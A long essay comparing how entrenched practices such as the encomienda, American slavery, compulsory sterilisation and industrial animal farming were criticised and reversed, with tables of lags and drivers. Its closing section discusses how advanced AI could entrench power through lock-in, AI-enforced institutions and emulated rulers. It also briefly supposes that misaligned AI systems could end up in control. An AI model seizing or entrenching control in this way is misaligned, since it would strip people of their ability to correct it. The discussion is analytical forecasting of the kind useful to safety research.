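The Crown was weak because it depended on the settlers. Someda points out that Peru's encomenderos served as the Crown's soldiers against both Indigenous rebels and discontented Spaniards. When Pedro de la Gasca defeated Pizarro in 1548, he had to reward the men who had helped him, and he gave them 150 encomiendas. A Dominican friar later counted 77 encomienda holders who had taken part in Pizarro's revolt. In 1549 the Crown tried a smaller reform, which let encomenderos collect tribute but no longer demand labour. La Gasca kept the decree secret because he expected another revolt. In November 1553 the authorities in Cuzco finally announced strict rules on personal service, and settlers rebelled within days. About 500 Spaniards and 2,000 Indians died before the revolt ended.

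The settlers offered the king a large sum to make their grants permanent, but Las Casas and La Gasca opposed this at a meeting in Valladolid in 1550, which put off the decision. The encomienda never became permanent property in most of the empire, and it faded over the next two centuries, partly because so many of the people who paid the tribute had died. By then Spain was using other kinds of forced labour, including a draft for the silver mines. The critics therefore limited the encomienda, but the people it harmed were still forced to work. Charles seems to have intended his orders to be enforced, unlike the Brazilian government that banned the slave trade in 1831, but his intention made little difference.

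### American slavery and cotton

The first United States census, in 1790, counted about 700,000 slaves. By 1860 there were nearly 4 million. Congress had banned the import of slaves starting in 1808, so almost all of this growth came from births. During the same seventy years, every northern state ended slavery or began to phase it out, Britain freed its slaves, and American abolitionists built a mass movement.

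American slavery might have weakened without cotton. In the 1780s some Virginians expected it to decline as tobacco exhausted their soil. Most of the South could grow only short-staple cotton, whose seeds stick to the fibre, and cleaning it by hand was too slow to be worthwhile. In 1793 Eli Whitney invented the cotton gin, which removed the seeds mechanically. The crop grew from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860, when cotton made up more than half of the country's exports. Like the engines that later enlarged whaling, the gin made slavery more profitable by saving labour at one stage of the work. Planters still used enslaved people to plant and pick the cotton.

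Owners and traders moved roughly a million enslaved people from the older states to the new cotton lands, breaking up many families. Slaveholders in Virginia no longer needed all their workers, but they could sell people further south, which gave them a reason to defend slavery. By 1860 the market value of American slaves was around $3 billion, more than that of the country's railways and factories together.

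As slavery became more valuable, its defenders changed their arguments. Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, had called slavery a great moral wrong, and in 1820 he compared it to holding "the wolf by the ear", which is dangerous but safer than letting go. In making this excuse, he conceded that slavery ought to end some day. After the slave revolt led by Nat Turner in 1831, Virginia's House of Delegates openly debated gradual emancipation and voted 73 to 58 against acting. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, arguing that the Senate should not even receive abolitionist petitions, called slavery "a positive good". The writer George Fitzhugh later claimed that slaves were better off than the wage workers of the North.

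Abolitionists may have provoked this change, since they had begun to demand immediate emancipation and to post pamphlets to the South. Slaveholders could have answered them with the old excuse, but anyone who admitted slavery was wrong had to explain why it should not end now. That became harder as slavery spread west and made slaveholders richer, so the growth of cotton gave them the motive for a new defence.

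Slaveholders could also keep criticism from taking effect. In 1835 a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist mail, and southern states punished people who circulated such writings. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives set aside antislavery petitions without discussing them, although mass petitions had just helped to win emancipation in Britain. Under the Constitution, three-fifths of a state's slaves counted toward its share of House seats, so growth in the slave population increased slaveholders' political power. They kept that power until the southern states seceded and were defeated in the Civil War.

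### The growth of industrial animal farming

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that the suffering of an animal should count as much as similar suffering in a human being. World meat production has roughly tripled since then, while the human population has doubled, so the amount per person has risen by about half. Much of the increase came from countries where people had become rich enough to buy more meat. The criticism may have had some effect, but any effect was much too small to offset rising incomes.

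Chicken production has grown fastest, which raises the number of animals killed, because it takes well over a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one cow. Forethought puts the number of chickens slaughtered at about 200 million a day, or 73 billion a year. Breeding has also changed the animals. G4Food's *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini* reports that the hen's wild ancestor lays 10 to 15 eggs a year, while a commercial hen lays 266 on average. Hens draw calcium from their bones to make the shells, so their bones break easily.

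### Whether it is a serious wrong

Singer argues that because pain is bad for whoever feels it, a creature's species is no better a reason to ignore its pain than a person's race. Chickens and pigs very probably feel pain, and industrial farms cause them a great deal of it to supply food that most people in rich countries could replace. The number of animals involved makes the argument hard to reject even for someone who cares much less about animals than about people. If a chicken's suffering mattered only a hundredth as much as similar suffering in a human, the suffering of the 73 billion chickens killed each year would still matter as much as similar suffering in 730 million people.

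One defense of animal farming is that moral rights belong only to beings who can reason and make agreements. On this view, it is hard to explain why babies have rights, and most people who eat meat do not fully accept it, since they think it wrong to torture a dog. Another defense is that most farm animals would not exist without farming. This justifies farming only if their lives are worth living, which is plausible for cattle on good pasture but much less so for a hen in a cage. Defenders can also say that nobody knows how intensely a bird suffers, and that cheap eggs and meat matter a good deal to poor families. Both points are fair, though uncertainty about suffering on this scale is also a reason for caution.

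Some experts disagree about what good treatment requires. According to *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (Vet Times, 2026), the American Veterinary Medical Association calls California's housing rules "not scientifically based" and wants vets to be free to choose what suits each herd. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, found no evidence that the association had consulted its members. Both sides still assume that pigs' welfare matters.

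The judgement that industrial farming is wrong has less support than the judgement that slavery was, because the animals cannot testify and people still disagree widely about farming. It has more support when judged by standards that defenders of industrial farming already hold. Nearly everyone condemns cruelty for trivial reasons, and many American states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, which would be unnecessary if those laws clearly allowed the practices. The case is strongest against close confinement and weakest against farms where animals live well.

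Brown suggests that even people who think meat production is cruel find it easy to keep eating meat because they never see the cruelty, only the meat in a shop or on a plate. He compares this with the slave trade, whose opponents had to make people look at what they already knew about. Several American states have made it a crime to film secretly on farms, though courts have struck down some of these laws.

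### Cage bans, pledges and the law in 2026

Voters have sometimes supported reform by large majorities. California's Proposition 12 passed with 63% of the vote in 2018, and a similar measure in Massachusetts passed with 78%, according to the Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026). Under these laws, pork sold in either state must come from farms, wherever they are, that give breeding sows room to turn around. The minimum is 24 square feet per sow, compared with 14 in the crates many farms use.

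Swiss voters were less willing, and in September 2022 about 63% of them rejected a proposal to end factory farming. It would have required all animal farming and imported animal products to meet at least the standards of Swiss organic farms, with up to 25 years to adapt. The proposal went much further than the American ones and was likely to raise prices much more, which probably explains much of the difference.

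Campaigners have also pressured companies. McDonald's promised in 2015 to stop buying eggs from caged hens for its American restaurants, and hundreds of other companies made similar pledges. Some large grocers missed their deadlines, but cage-free housing still grew substantially. In the mid-2010s, roughly a tenth of American hens lived outside cages. By 2025, over 45% did, according to a campaign group quoted in Progressive Grocer's *Trump Administration Blames California for High Egg Prices*.

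The European Union banned the barest cages from 2012 but still allows "enriched" ones, which have a perch and a nest and must give each hen at least 750 square centimetres. About 135 million hens, 34.5% of the EU's flock, lived in them in 2025. A petition to end cages, registered in 2018, gathered 1.4 million signatures, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed the date and refused to set another. According to The Brussels Times' *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*, the campaigners asked to see the Commission's file after reports of lobbying by the farm industry. On 25 November 2026, according to the General Court of the European Union's *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026), judges ruled that the Commission had broken EU law by setting no new timetable, but they did not grant access to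 the file. The ruling requires the Commission to set a date but does not require anyone to ban cages.

An EU proposal on caged hens was due on 9 December 2026. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* describes a leaked draft that would give existing farms 12 years to convert, so the last cages might not disappear until 2040, 22 years after campaigners registered the petition. The draft puts the extra cost at about 0.3 cents an egg, part of it for ending the killing of male chicks. Someone who ate an egg every day would pay about one euro more a year. The timetable is slow because farmers have already paid for their cages, and it therefore has little to do with what consumers can afford. Even a full ban would not end industrial egg farming, because a cage-free barn may hold nine hens per square metre, or about 1,100 square centimetres for each hen, according to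 G4Food.

In the United States, the dispute is over whether states may keep their existing laws. The Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 in 2023. The pork industry then turned to Congress, where the Save Our Bacon Act would stop states from applying such rules to animals raised elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* reports that the House of Representatives passed a farm bill containing this provision on 30 April 2026, and that a Senate committee approved a version without it on 16 September. In early December the two chambers had still not agreed. SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026) reports that some House Republicans were warning that the provision could stop the whole bill from passing. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January.

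The federal government has also sued states over their egg laws. A judge dismissed its case against Michigan because the government could not show that the law had harmed it (CBS News, *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production*). In October 2026 another judge let the case against California go ahead but allowed the state to appeal (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*).

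Some producers now defend these laws because they profit from them, which makes the laws harder to repeal. Joe Maxwell, a hog farmer in Missouri, gets about 5% more for pigs he sells in California, and he opposes the Save Our Bacon provision because he could lose that market.

### Meat substitutes

If substitutes make it easier to abandon a practice, good imitation meat should help chickens more than philosophical arguments have. So far, though, plant-based meat accounts for only about 1% of American retail meat sales, and its sales have fallen since about 2021. It usually costs more than meat, and many people like it less.

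Price is only part of the problem. Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk (2020) asked American consumers to choose between burgers in an online survey. When all the burgers cost the same, the predicted shares were 72% for ordinary beef, 23% for two plant-based burgers combined, and 5% for meat grown from animal cells. Survey answers can differ from what people buy, and tastes may change as the products improve. A 23% market share would also be a large increase from 1%. But these figures suggest that most people would keep eating animals even if a substitute cost the same.

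Producers can also try to keep substitutes off the market. In 2023 Italy banned the sale of meat grown from cells, and Florida and Alabama did the same in 2024, before companies could make it cheaply or in quantity. Livestock farmers have good reason to fight a substitute because they would lose their business if it succeeded. São Paulo's coffee planters did not face this threat from the immigrants who replaced their slaves, because the planters employed them.

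### Compulsory sterilisation as a reform

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. About thirty other American states followed, and by the 1970s surgeons had sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws, about a third of them in California. Supporters included doctors, social workers and university scientists, who believed people inherited mental disability, criminality and even poverty. They presented the operation as kinder than locking people up until they were too old to have children.

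State courts struck down several of the early sterilisation laws, often because they gave patients no fair hearing. Reformers responded by drafting better ones. Virginia's 1924 law provided for notice, a hearing and an appeal, and the state tested it on Carrie Buck, a teenager whose foster family had put her in an institution after she became pregnant. She later said that a relative of theirs had raped her. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the law eight to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a state that could compel vaccination could also compel sterilisation. The improved procedure made the law respectable but did not protect Buck, whose lawyer was an old associate of the people who wanted to sterilise her. American states made similar procedural changes to their death penalty laws after 1972.

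Sweden passed a sterilisation law in 1934, widened it in 1941 and kept it until the mid-1970s. Doctors sterilised about 63,000 people, more than 90% of them women. Many had consented, but officials could obtain consent by making sterilisation a condition of an abortion or of release from an institution. The law was part of the same social reform movement as the welfare state. Alva and Gunnar Myrdal, who did much to persuade Swedes that the state should support families with children, also supported sterilising people they considered unfit to be parents. A state that helps pay for raising children has a financial reason to care who has them. Sweden began to compensate victims only in 1999, two years after articles by the journalist Maciej Zaremba caused a public outcry.

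Compulsory sterilisation had critics from the start. The Catholic Church condemned it in 1930, and the only dissenting judge in *Buck v. Bell* was a Catholic. Many educated people could dismiss such objections as religious resistance to science. Anyone in 1930 who expected moral progress to come from science and public health would probably have taken the wrong side on sterilisation.

Elizabeth Anderson's test, which looks at how a change came about, would have given a better answer. Patients had no part in writing the sterilisation laws, and the experts who judged them unfit also decided whether they were competent to object.

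### When criticism fails

Cotton and chicken both became more profitable as criticism grew, so their producers had a stronger incentive to defend them and more money to do so. But a practice can survive criticism without becoming more profitable. Nobody grew rich from sterilisation, although it saved institutions the cost of keeping people for decades. Settlers valued the encomienda mainly as a secure income, which they regarded as their reward for the conquest.

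Distance or walls hid the harm in all four cases. Few Spaniards in Castile ever saw an encomienda, and few shoppers have been inside a broiler shed. The victims also had little leverage, so they depended on other people's consciences. But lack of leverage alone cannot explain why moral criticism failed in these cases. Suspects under torture and prisoners awaiting execution had even less leverage than slaves, and reformers still helped them.

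Britain's slave trade shared most of these conditions, but its critics still got it abolished. The planters had few firm supporters in the House of Commons, and once Parliament passed a law, the navy and the customs service would enforce it. In Peru, by contrast, the encomenderos made up the army. American slaveholders controlled their own state governments and could block action in Congress, and the officials who ran the sterilisation programmes were also responsible for hearing objections to them. Criticism seems most likely to fail where the defenders of a practice control the means of enforcing a ban. One comparison cannot prove this, especially since the other cases were chosen because criticism had failed in them.

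Livestock farmers have less power than slaveholders had. They have slowed and limited European and American reforms but have not stopped them altogether. The animals are in a worse position than any human group, because slaves could flee to an enemy army and later testify about what their owners had done. Forethought expects the same difficulty with digital minds, which designers could build to never complain. Chickens will always need people to act for them, and so far most people have been willing to do so only when they had to give up very little.

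## How long reversals took and what drove them

Women in New Zealand won the vote about eight years after they began to campaign for it. Las Casas began attacking the encomienda in 1514, and it lasted for generations after his death. Because the cases vary so much, any general claim about how long societies take to correct a wrong depends on which cases are included and what counts as the start.

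### The lags compared

The last column of the table below shows how long each practice took to end legally, followed by how long it took to end in fact where the two differ. The campaigns against French torture and industrial farming had no founding meeting to mark their start, so their start dates are the years Beccaria's and Singer's books were published. "None" means the country had no organised campaign, and a dash means there is no firm date.

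| Case | Early criticism | First organised campaign | Legal end | Practical end | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial torture, Prussia | 1500s | None | 1740–54 | 1754 | None |
| Judicial torture, France | 1500s | 1764 | 1780–88 | 1788 | 16–24 |
| British slave trade | 1688 | 1787 | 1807 | Soon after | 20 |
| British colonial slavery | 1688 | 1787 | 1833 | 1838 | 46 / 51 |
| Slavery, Saint-Domingue | — | 1791 (revolt) | 1793 | 1804 | 2 / 13 |
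| Slavery, United States | 1688 | 1770s | 1865 | 1865 | About 90 |
| Brazilian slave trade | — | None | 1831 | About 1852 | None |
| Slavery, Brazil | — | 1869 | 1888 | 1888 | 19 |
| Serfdom, Prussia | — | None | 1810 | After 1848 | None |
| Serfdom, Russia | Late 1700s | None | 1861 | After 1881 | None |
| Votes for British working men | — | 1838 | 1918 | 1918 | 80 |
| Votes for women, New Zealand | — | Mid-1880s | 1893 | 1893 | About 8 |
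| Votes for women, Britain | — | 1866 | 1918–28 | 1928 | 52–62 |
| Votes for women, Switzerland | — | 1909 | 1971 | 1990 | 62 / 81 |
| Foot-binding | 1200s | 1874 | 1912 | Late 1940s | 38 / about 75 |
| Death penalty, West Germany | — | 1848 | 1949 | 1949 | 101 |
| Death penalty, Britain and France | — | — | 1969, 1981 | 1965, 1981 | — |
| Soviet mass camps | — | None | 1960 | 1953–60 | None |
| Romanian abortion ban | 1966 | None | 1989 | 1989 | None |
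| China's one-child limit | 1979 | 2004 | 2016 | 2016 | About 12 |
| Encomienda | 1514 | — | 1542, revoked 1545 | Faded by the 1700s | — |
| Compulsory sterilisation, Sweden | 1930 | None | Mid-1970s | Mid-1970s | None |
| Commercial whaling | — | 1972 | 1986, with exceptions | Not ended | 14 / 54 so far |
| Industrial animal farming | 1975 | 1975 | Not ended | Not ended | 51 so far |

British colonial slavery took 150 years to end if we count from the Germantown protest of 1688, but 51 if we count from the London committee of 1787. We could also reasonably count from the 1760s and 1770s, which gives about 70 years. Lawlor and Wood quote Brown's observation that resistance by enslaved people helped put slaveholding on trial in English and Scottish courts in those decades. The starting date matters even more for foot-binding, because a thirteenth-century scholar complained about the practice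 some 600 years before the first society against it was formed.

Counting from the first campaign is more useful to campaigners, but it overstates how quickly campaigns succeed. People tend to organise when they think they have a chance, and part of the work may already be done by then. Brazil's 19-year count, for example, starts after Britain had closed the slave trade and the emperor had raised the future of slavery with his ministers.

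### Why averages mislead

An average of completed reversals leaves out the longest waits, because practices that have not ended have no end date. Suppose three campaigns succeed after 20, 40 and 60 years, and two others have still not succeeded after 150. The successful campaigns took 40 years on average. But the median wait for all five is 60 years, because the third shortest wait is 60 whatever happens to the two unfinished campaigns. The mean for all five is unknown, but it must be more than (20 + 40 + 60 + 150 + 150) ÷ 5 = 84 years, and if either unfinished campaign never succeeds, there is no finite mean.

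In the thirteen rows of the table that have both a campaign and a practical end, the lags average about 49 years and have a median of 51, using the longer figure where there are two. Adding whaling and industrial farming raises the median only slightly, to between 51 and 62. This small change does not show that the median is reliable, because the cases were chosen mainly to study reversals. If the table also included thirteen campaigns that had each failed for more than a century, the median would be above 90.

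Averages also hide reversals that did not last. A historian writing in 1795 would have counted French colonial slavery as abolished within a few years of the first revolt, and one writing in 1875 would have counted Black men in the American South as having won the vote, but both changes were later undone. Too little time may have passed to know whether the most recent end dates in the table are final.

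### The drivers compared

The next table shows which drivers were present in each case. "Partly" means the driver was weak, disputed or confined to one region. The last column counts new monarchs, new dictators or party leaders, and new regimes, but not ordinary changes of ministry, which happen too often to explain much. The five practices at the bottom were not reversed during the period given.

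| Case | Public campaign | Leverage | Substitute | External coercion | Interstate competition | New ruler or regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial torture, Prussia | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Judicial torture, France | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| British slave trade | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| British colonial slavery | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Slavery, Saint-Domingue | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
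| Slavery, United States | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Brazilian slave trade | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Slavery, Brazil | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Serfdom, Prussia | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Serfdom, Russia | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Votes for British working men | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Votes for women | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
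| Foot-binding | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Death penalty, West Germany | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Death penalty, Britain and France | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Soviet mass camps | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Romanian abortion ban | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| China's one-child limit | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Survived:* encomienda, 1542–45 | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
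| *Survived:* American slavery to 1860 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| *Survived:* compulsory sterilisation to about 1970 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Survived:* whaling since 1986 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Survived:* industrial animal farming | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |

No driver was necessary, since each is missing from several of the eighteen reversals. Seven had no public campaign, and in nine the people harmed had no real leverage. No driver was sufficient either. Campaigns against American slavery failed for decades, and slave revolts nearly always failed. Whaling continued after substitutes became available, and Brazil evaded British demands to end its slave trade for twenty years before warships entered its harbours. Rivalry with other states strengthened Russian serfdom before helping to end it. New leaders also started some of these practices, including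 China's one-child limit and Romania's abortion ban.

In the table, every reversal without a full campaign had a new ruler or regime, a foreign rival or a foreign power threatening the state. None of the five surviving practices faced such a shock during the period shown, and American slavery ended only after one came in 1861. Practices therefore seem to have ended either through a campaign that won over an existing government or through a shock that gave a government new reasons to act. The table makes it easy to overrate the effect of shocks, because it omits the many wars and revolutions that left entrenched practices alone, such as the American Revolution, which left slavery in place across the South.

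The evidence also can't show how much each driver contributed. Six drivers, each present or absent, allow 64 combinations, and there are only eighteen reversals. Even for British slavery, the best-studied case, Lawlor and Wood doubt that anyone could separate the effects of petitions, boycotts, lawsuits and revolts well enough to rank them.

The closest thing to a necessary condition is that someone able to enforce the change had a reason to make it, or at least little to lose by it. This is nearly a truism, but it is informative when we can identify the enforcers beforehand, as with the settlers in Peru and the navy in Britain.

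### Linked cases

The eighteen reversals are not independent observations, because later reformers often copied or obeyed earlier ones. Lawlor and Wood stress that the slave trade did not end through a treaty among equals. Denmark and the United States banned their trades at about the same time as Britain, but France, Portugal and Spain were less willing, so Britain bribed and pressured them to end theirs.

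A standard formula shows how much such links matter. If every pair among *n* cases has a correlation of *r*, the cases provide only as much information about the average as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. If 20 countries abolish a practice and the correlation between each pair is 0.5, they provide as much information as 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9, independent cases. With 200 countries the figure is still just under 2, so adding more countries that copied one another adds almost no information.

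The reversals were linked, though nobody knows how strongly they are correlated. Quaker networks joined American and British abolitionists, the French Revolution shaped events in Saint-Domingue, and Swiss suffragists could point to women voting across Europe. Grouping the reversals by such links leaves perhaps six to eight clusters, and even these are not fully separate. The abolitions of slavery form one main cluster, which is part of Brown's case that abolition was not inevitable.

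Pressure can also produce what looks like independent agreement. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which had treated polygamy as a defining religious practice. Under heavy federal pressure, its president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Someone surveying Mormons today would find sincere moral agreement but couldn't tell from the responses that it began under pressure.

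Campaigns can also succeed faster when they can point to an earlier reversal elsewhere, which may help explain why Brazil's campaign against slavery took 19 years and Britain's took 51. But an earlier example doesn't guarantee a quick reversal, since Swiss women waited far longer for the vote than women in New Zealand did.

### Anderson on contention

Elizabeth Anderson starts from the idea that power corrupts moral judgement. People who can impose their wishes on others without answering for it easily mistake what they want for what is right. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* recounts Anderson's example of the French philosopher Condorcet, who accepted that human rights ruled out slavery but still wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that freed slaves would form vengeful mobs, and that their former masters, whose cruelty he knew about, could teach them to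 use freedom responsibly. This distorted view of the facts let him hold the right principle without calling for immediate abolition.

Anderson's remedy is contention, by which she means any challenge to the moral and legal principles that govern how people treat one another, including argument, litigation, protest and revolution. Contention forces powerful people to listen by making it harmful to them to ignore a claim, and it gives them information. Slaves who escaped or fought back made officials see how masters behaved, and Black soldiers gave white people evidence against the belief that slaves were unfit for freedom.

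Tam objects that the campaign against the British slave trade does not fit. Most of those who ran it, signed its petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons. Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano took part but were a small minority, and Cugoano was unusual in wanting to end slavery itself. Tam also argues that the public did not need its biases corrected, because Britons already thought slavery wrong and the trade's defenders argued mainly from national economic interest. She thinks people kept quiet because of shared expectations about what Britons took pride in, and that the campaign succeeded by persuading them that the trade disgraced them as a nation.

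The table of drivers supports Tam on the slave trade and Anderson on emancipation. The people harmed had strong leverage in all four cases where slavery itself ended, but almost none in half of the eighteen reversals. Contention by the oppressed therefore cannot be a general explanation of why practices end. Anderson could answer that the lawsuits of the 1760s and 1770s were also contention and helped prepare the campaign of 1787. That is a fair reply for slavery, but it does not explain the end of French torture or the death penalty.

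Her account works better as an explanation of what societies learn from a reversal. Russian peasants spent decades paying for land after the 1861 emancipation, partly because officials and landowners had set the terms without them. The lag doesn't measure how the victims fared, since a reform can be quick and still leave them badly off. But the oppressed do not always get good terms even when they win. Saint-Domingue's former slaves defeated their masters, and their own general then sent them back to the plantations.

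### Buchanan and Powell on secure conditions

Buchanan and Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that people develop hostility to outsiders when they grow up with signs that outsiders are dangerous, such as infectious disease, violence or competition for scarce resources. They compare this to water fleas, some of which grow armour only if they detect traces of predators in the water. Where signs of danger are weak, and especially where strangers can gain by trading with one another, they think people can extend moral concern beyond their own group.

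Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in secure and fairly prosperous societies. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the term strange but thinks the point is probably right. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets tended to offer fairer shares. Buchanan and Powell also note that large-scale condemnation of slavery and concern for animals roughly coincided with the rise in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. They consider security necessary but not sufficient, and say British abolitionists also needed widespread literacy, free expression and a government that responded to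 public opinion.

The dates in the table of lags fit the security explanation quite well. Nearly all the lasting reversals came after 1750, and war with France helped delay the ban on the British slave trade. But print, strong states and mass politics spread over the same period, so we cannot tell from the dates whether security was the cause. The cases are also linked, so a worldwide turn against slavery that began in one cluster is close to a single observation.

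Many of the reversals also came in dangerous times. France freed the slaves of Saint-Domingue while fighting two empires, the Union turned to emancipation during a civil war, and Prussia freed its serfs after a crushing defeat. Buchanan and Powell can reply that they are explaining widespread moral concern, and that a commissioner who frees slaves because he needs soldiers has not shown such concern. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the theory, because much of the record consists of rulers acting from need and people winning their own freedom rather than a secure public extending its sympathy.

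Reversals that were later undone are a harder test of Buchanan and Powell's theory. They predict that gains in inclusion can erode when harsh conditions return, or when many people believe they have. But peace with Britain allowed Napoleon to send an army to restore slavery, and southern states disfranchised Black voters in peacetime, when northern politicians no longer needed Black soldiers or votes. In both cases, greater security made it safer to abandon people who had been useful in a crisis. The theory could still explain the southern case if white voters wrongly believed they were under threat and their leaders encouraged the belief. Testing this would require evidence of what those voters feared before the disfranchisement, because otherwise any regression could be counted as proof of fear.

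Buchanan and Powell find animal welfare especially encouraging because the pressure for it comes entirely from outside the group that suffers. Anderson's account fits this case worst, since animals cannot contest their own treatment. But rising incomes have increased meat consumption as well as concern for animals.

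## Whether these drivers would survive advanced AI

Every reversal so far happened in a society that relied on human workers and soldiers and had rulers who grew old. Advanced AI might change all of this. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. No existing system meets that definition, so claims about AGI's effects are forecasts that nobody can yet check against history. Experiments with existing chatbots test only how AI affects persuasion and moral advice.

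### Leverage when rulers need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could deprive almost everyone of leverage. States need their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, and this need may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. If AI did most of the work, it would also produce most of the tax revenue, and a government would lose less by ignoring a strike. Soldiers and police can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt, but automated forces that reliably obeyed the government would do neither.

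Enforcement would also need fewer people. China's birth limits relied on millions of part-time enforcers, any of whom could choose to ignore a neighbour's violation. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance.

The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should tax AI now, before they lose the incentive to do so. It also falsely claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Rulers who don't need taxes may still spend heavily to keep people loyal. Saudi Arabia already got most of its revenue from oil when it abolished slavery in 1962, so a rentier state can end an entrenched practice, though its citizens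 have less power to insist on it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. Technological upheaval has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811–12 to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. These are good reasons to expect a struggle, but they do not show that people would keep their leverage after losing one. Jedlička himself notes that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. He also expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies could form a bloc to defend those companies, much as the encomenderos defended their grants.

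AI could weaken public campaigns as well as revolts. In half of the eighteen reversals the victims had no real leverage, but the people who campaigned for them often did. British Dissenters, for example, could decide close elections, and the government needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect sympathisers to lose influence along with victims.

### A world with one dominant power

Interstate competition and external coercion both need at least two powers. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AI could leave one country or alliance far stronger than all the others. If AI systems speed up the development of better AI, a small lead could soon become a decisive one. The winner could then keep a cruel or wasteful institution without losing ground to a rival, and no other country could force it to stop. Several powers might also put little pressure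 on one another if new technology made defence much easier than attack.

Foreign countries can also influence a society by example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Under a single world government, nobody could make that comparison.

A dominant power can still reform itself. No rival forced Britain to ban its slave trade in 1807, and Britain then used its strength to suppress other countries' slave trades. But a dominant power can impose its mistakes just as easily, so the result would depend heavily on whether a reform campaign happened to succeed in that one society.

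Competition does not always favour reform, as Russian serfdom showed. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry to push governments to hand more of their defence and administration to AI, because those that rely on humans may fall behind. Competition would then reduce citizens' leverage well before any country won. Jedlička doubts that this would happen the same way everywhere, because the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions and already regulate AI differently. If he is right, some countries could remain as examples to the rest, as long as no country gains a decisive lead.

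### Rulers and institutions that do not change

The Soviet Union began to empty its camps within weeks of Stalin's death. MacAskill imagines Stalin instead uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of him could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Better medicine might also let human rulers live much longer.

Finnveden and colleagues report conflicting views of how much this would matter. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggested that without ageing the average dictator would rule only about four years longer. A few very long reigns may account for much of that average gain. If one dictator in ten now rules until old age stops him, an average gain of four years means about forty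 more years for each of those dictators. Automated security forces could also prevent many of the coups and revolts that remove the others.

An institution could outlast any ruler. In Finnveden and colleagues' account, a dominant government could build AGI systems to enforce a constitution and store copies of them around the world. When a new question arose, the government could restart the original version and ask for a ruling, or let many copies vote. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of misjudging a case, a majority vote of three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote of five about 0.001%. Voting would not correct a mistake that all the copies share, such as a goal that the designers specified badly.

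Giving an AI system the goals its designers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think it can probably be solved well enough for this purpose, given enough time and money. If it isn't solved, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in control, so failure would not bring back ordinary politics.

They claim only that such institutions are feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would build them. They define a feature of the future as locked in once its range of likely long-run outcomes has become much smaller. The feature can be good or bad. For example, a government might make voting and free moral debate permanent and leave everything else open to change, which would protect the ability to make corrections later.

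Lock-in can happen gradually. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and then uses those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a society has a 20% chance of correcting some wrong in the first century, and the people who gain from the wrong halve that chance in each century after that. The chance that the society ever corrects it is only about 35%, however long it survives. If the chance stayed at 20% a century, correction would eventually be almost certain. The option value argument is much weaker if the chance keeps falling.

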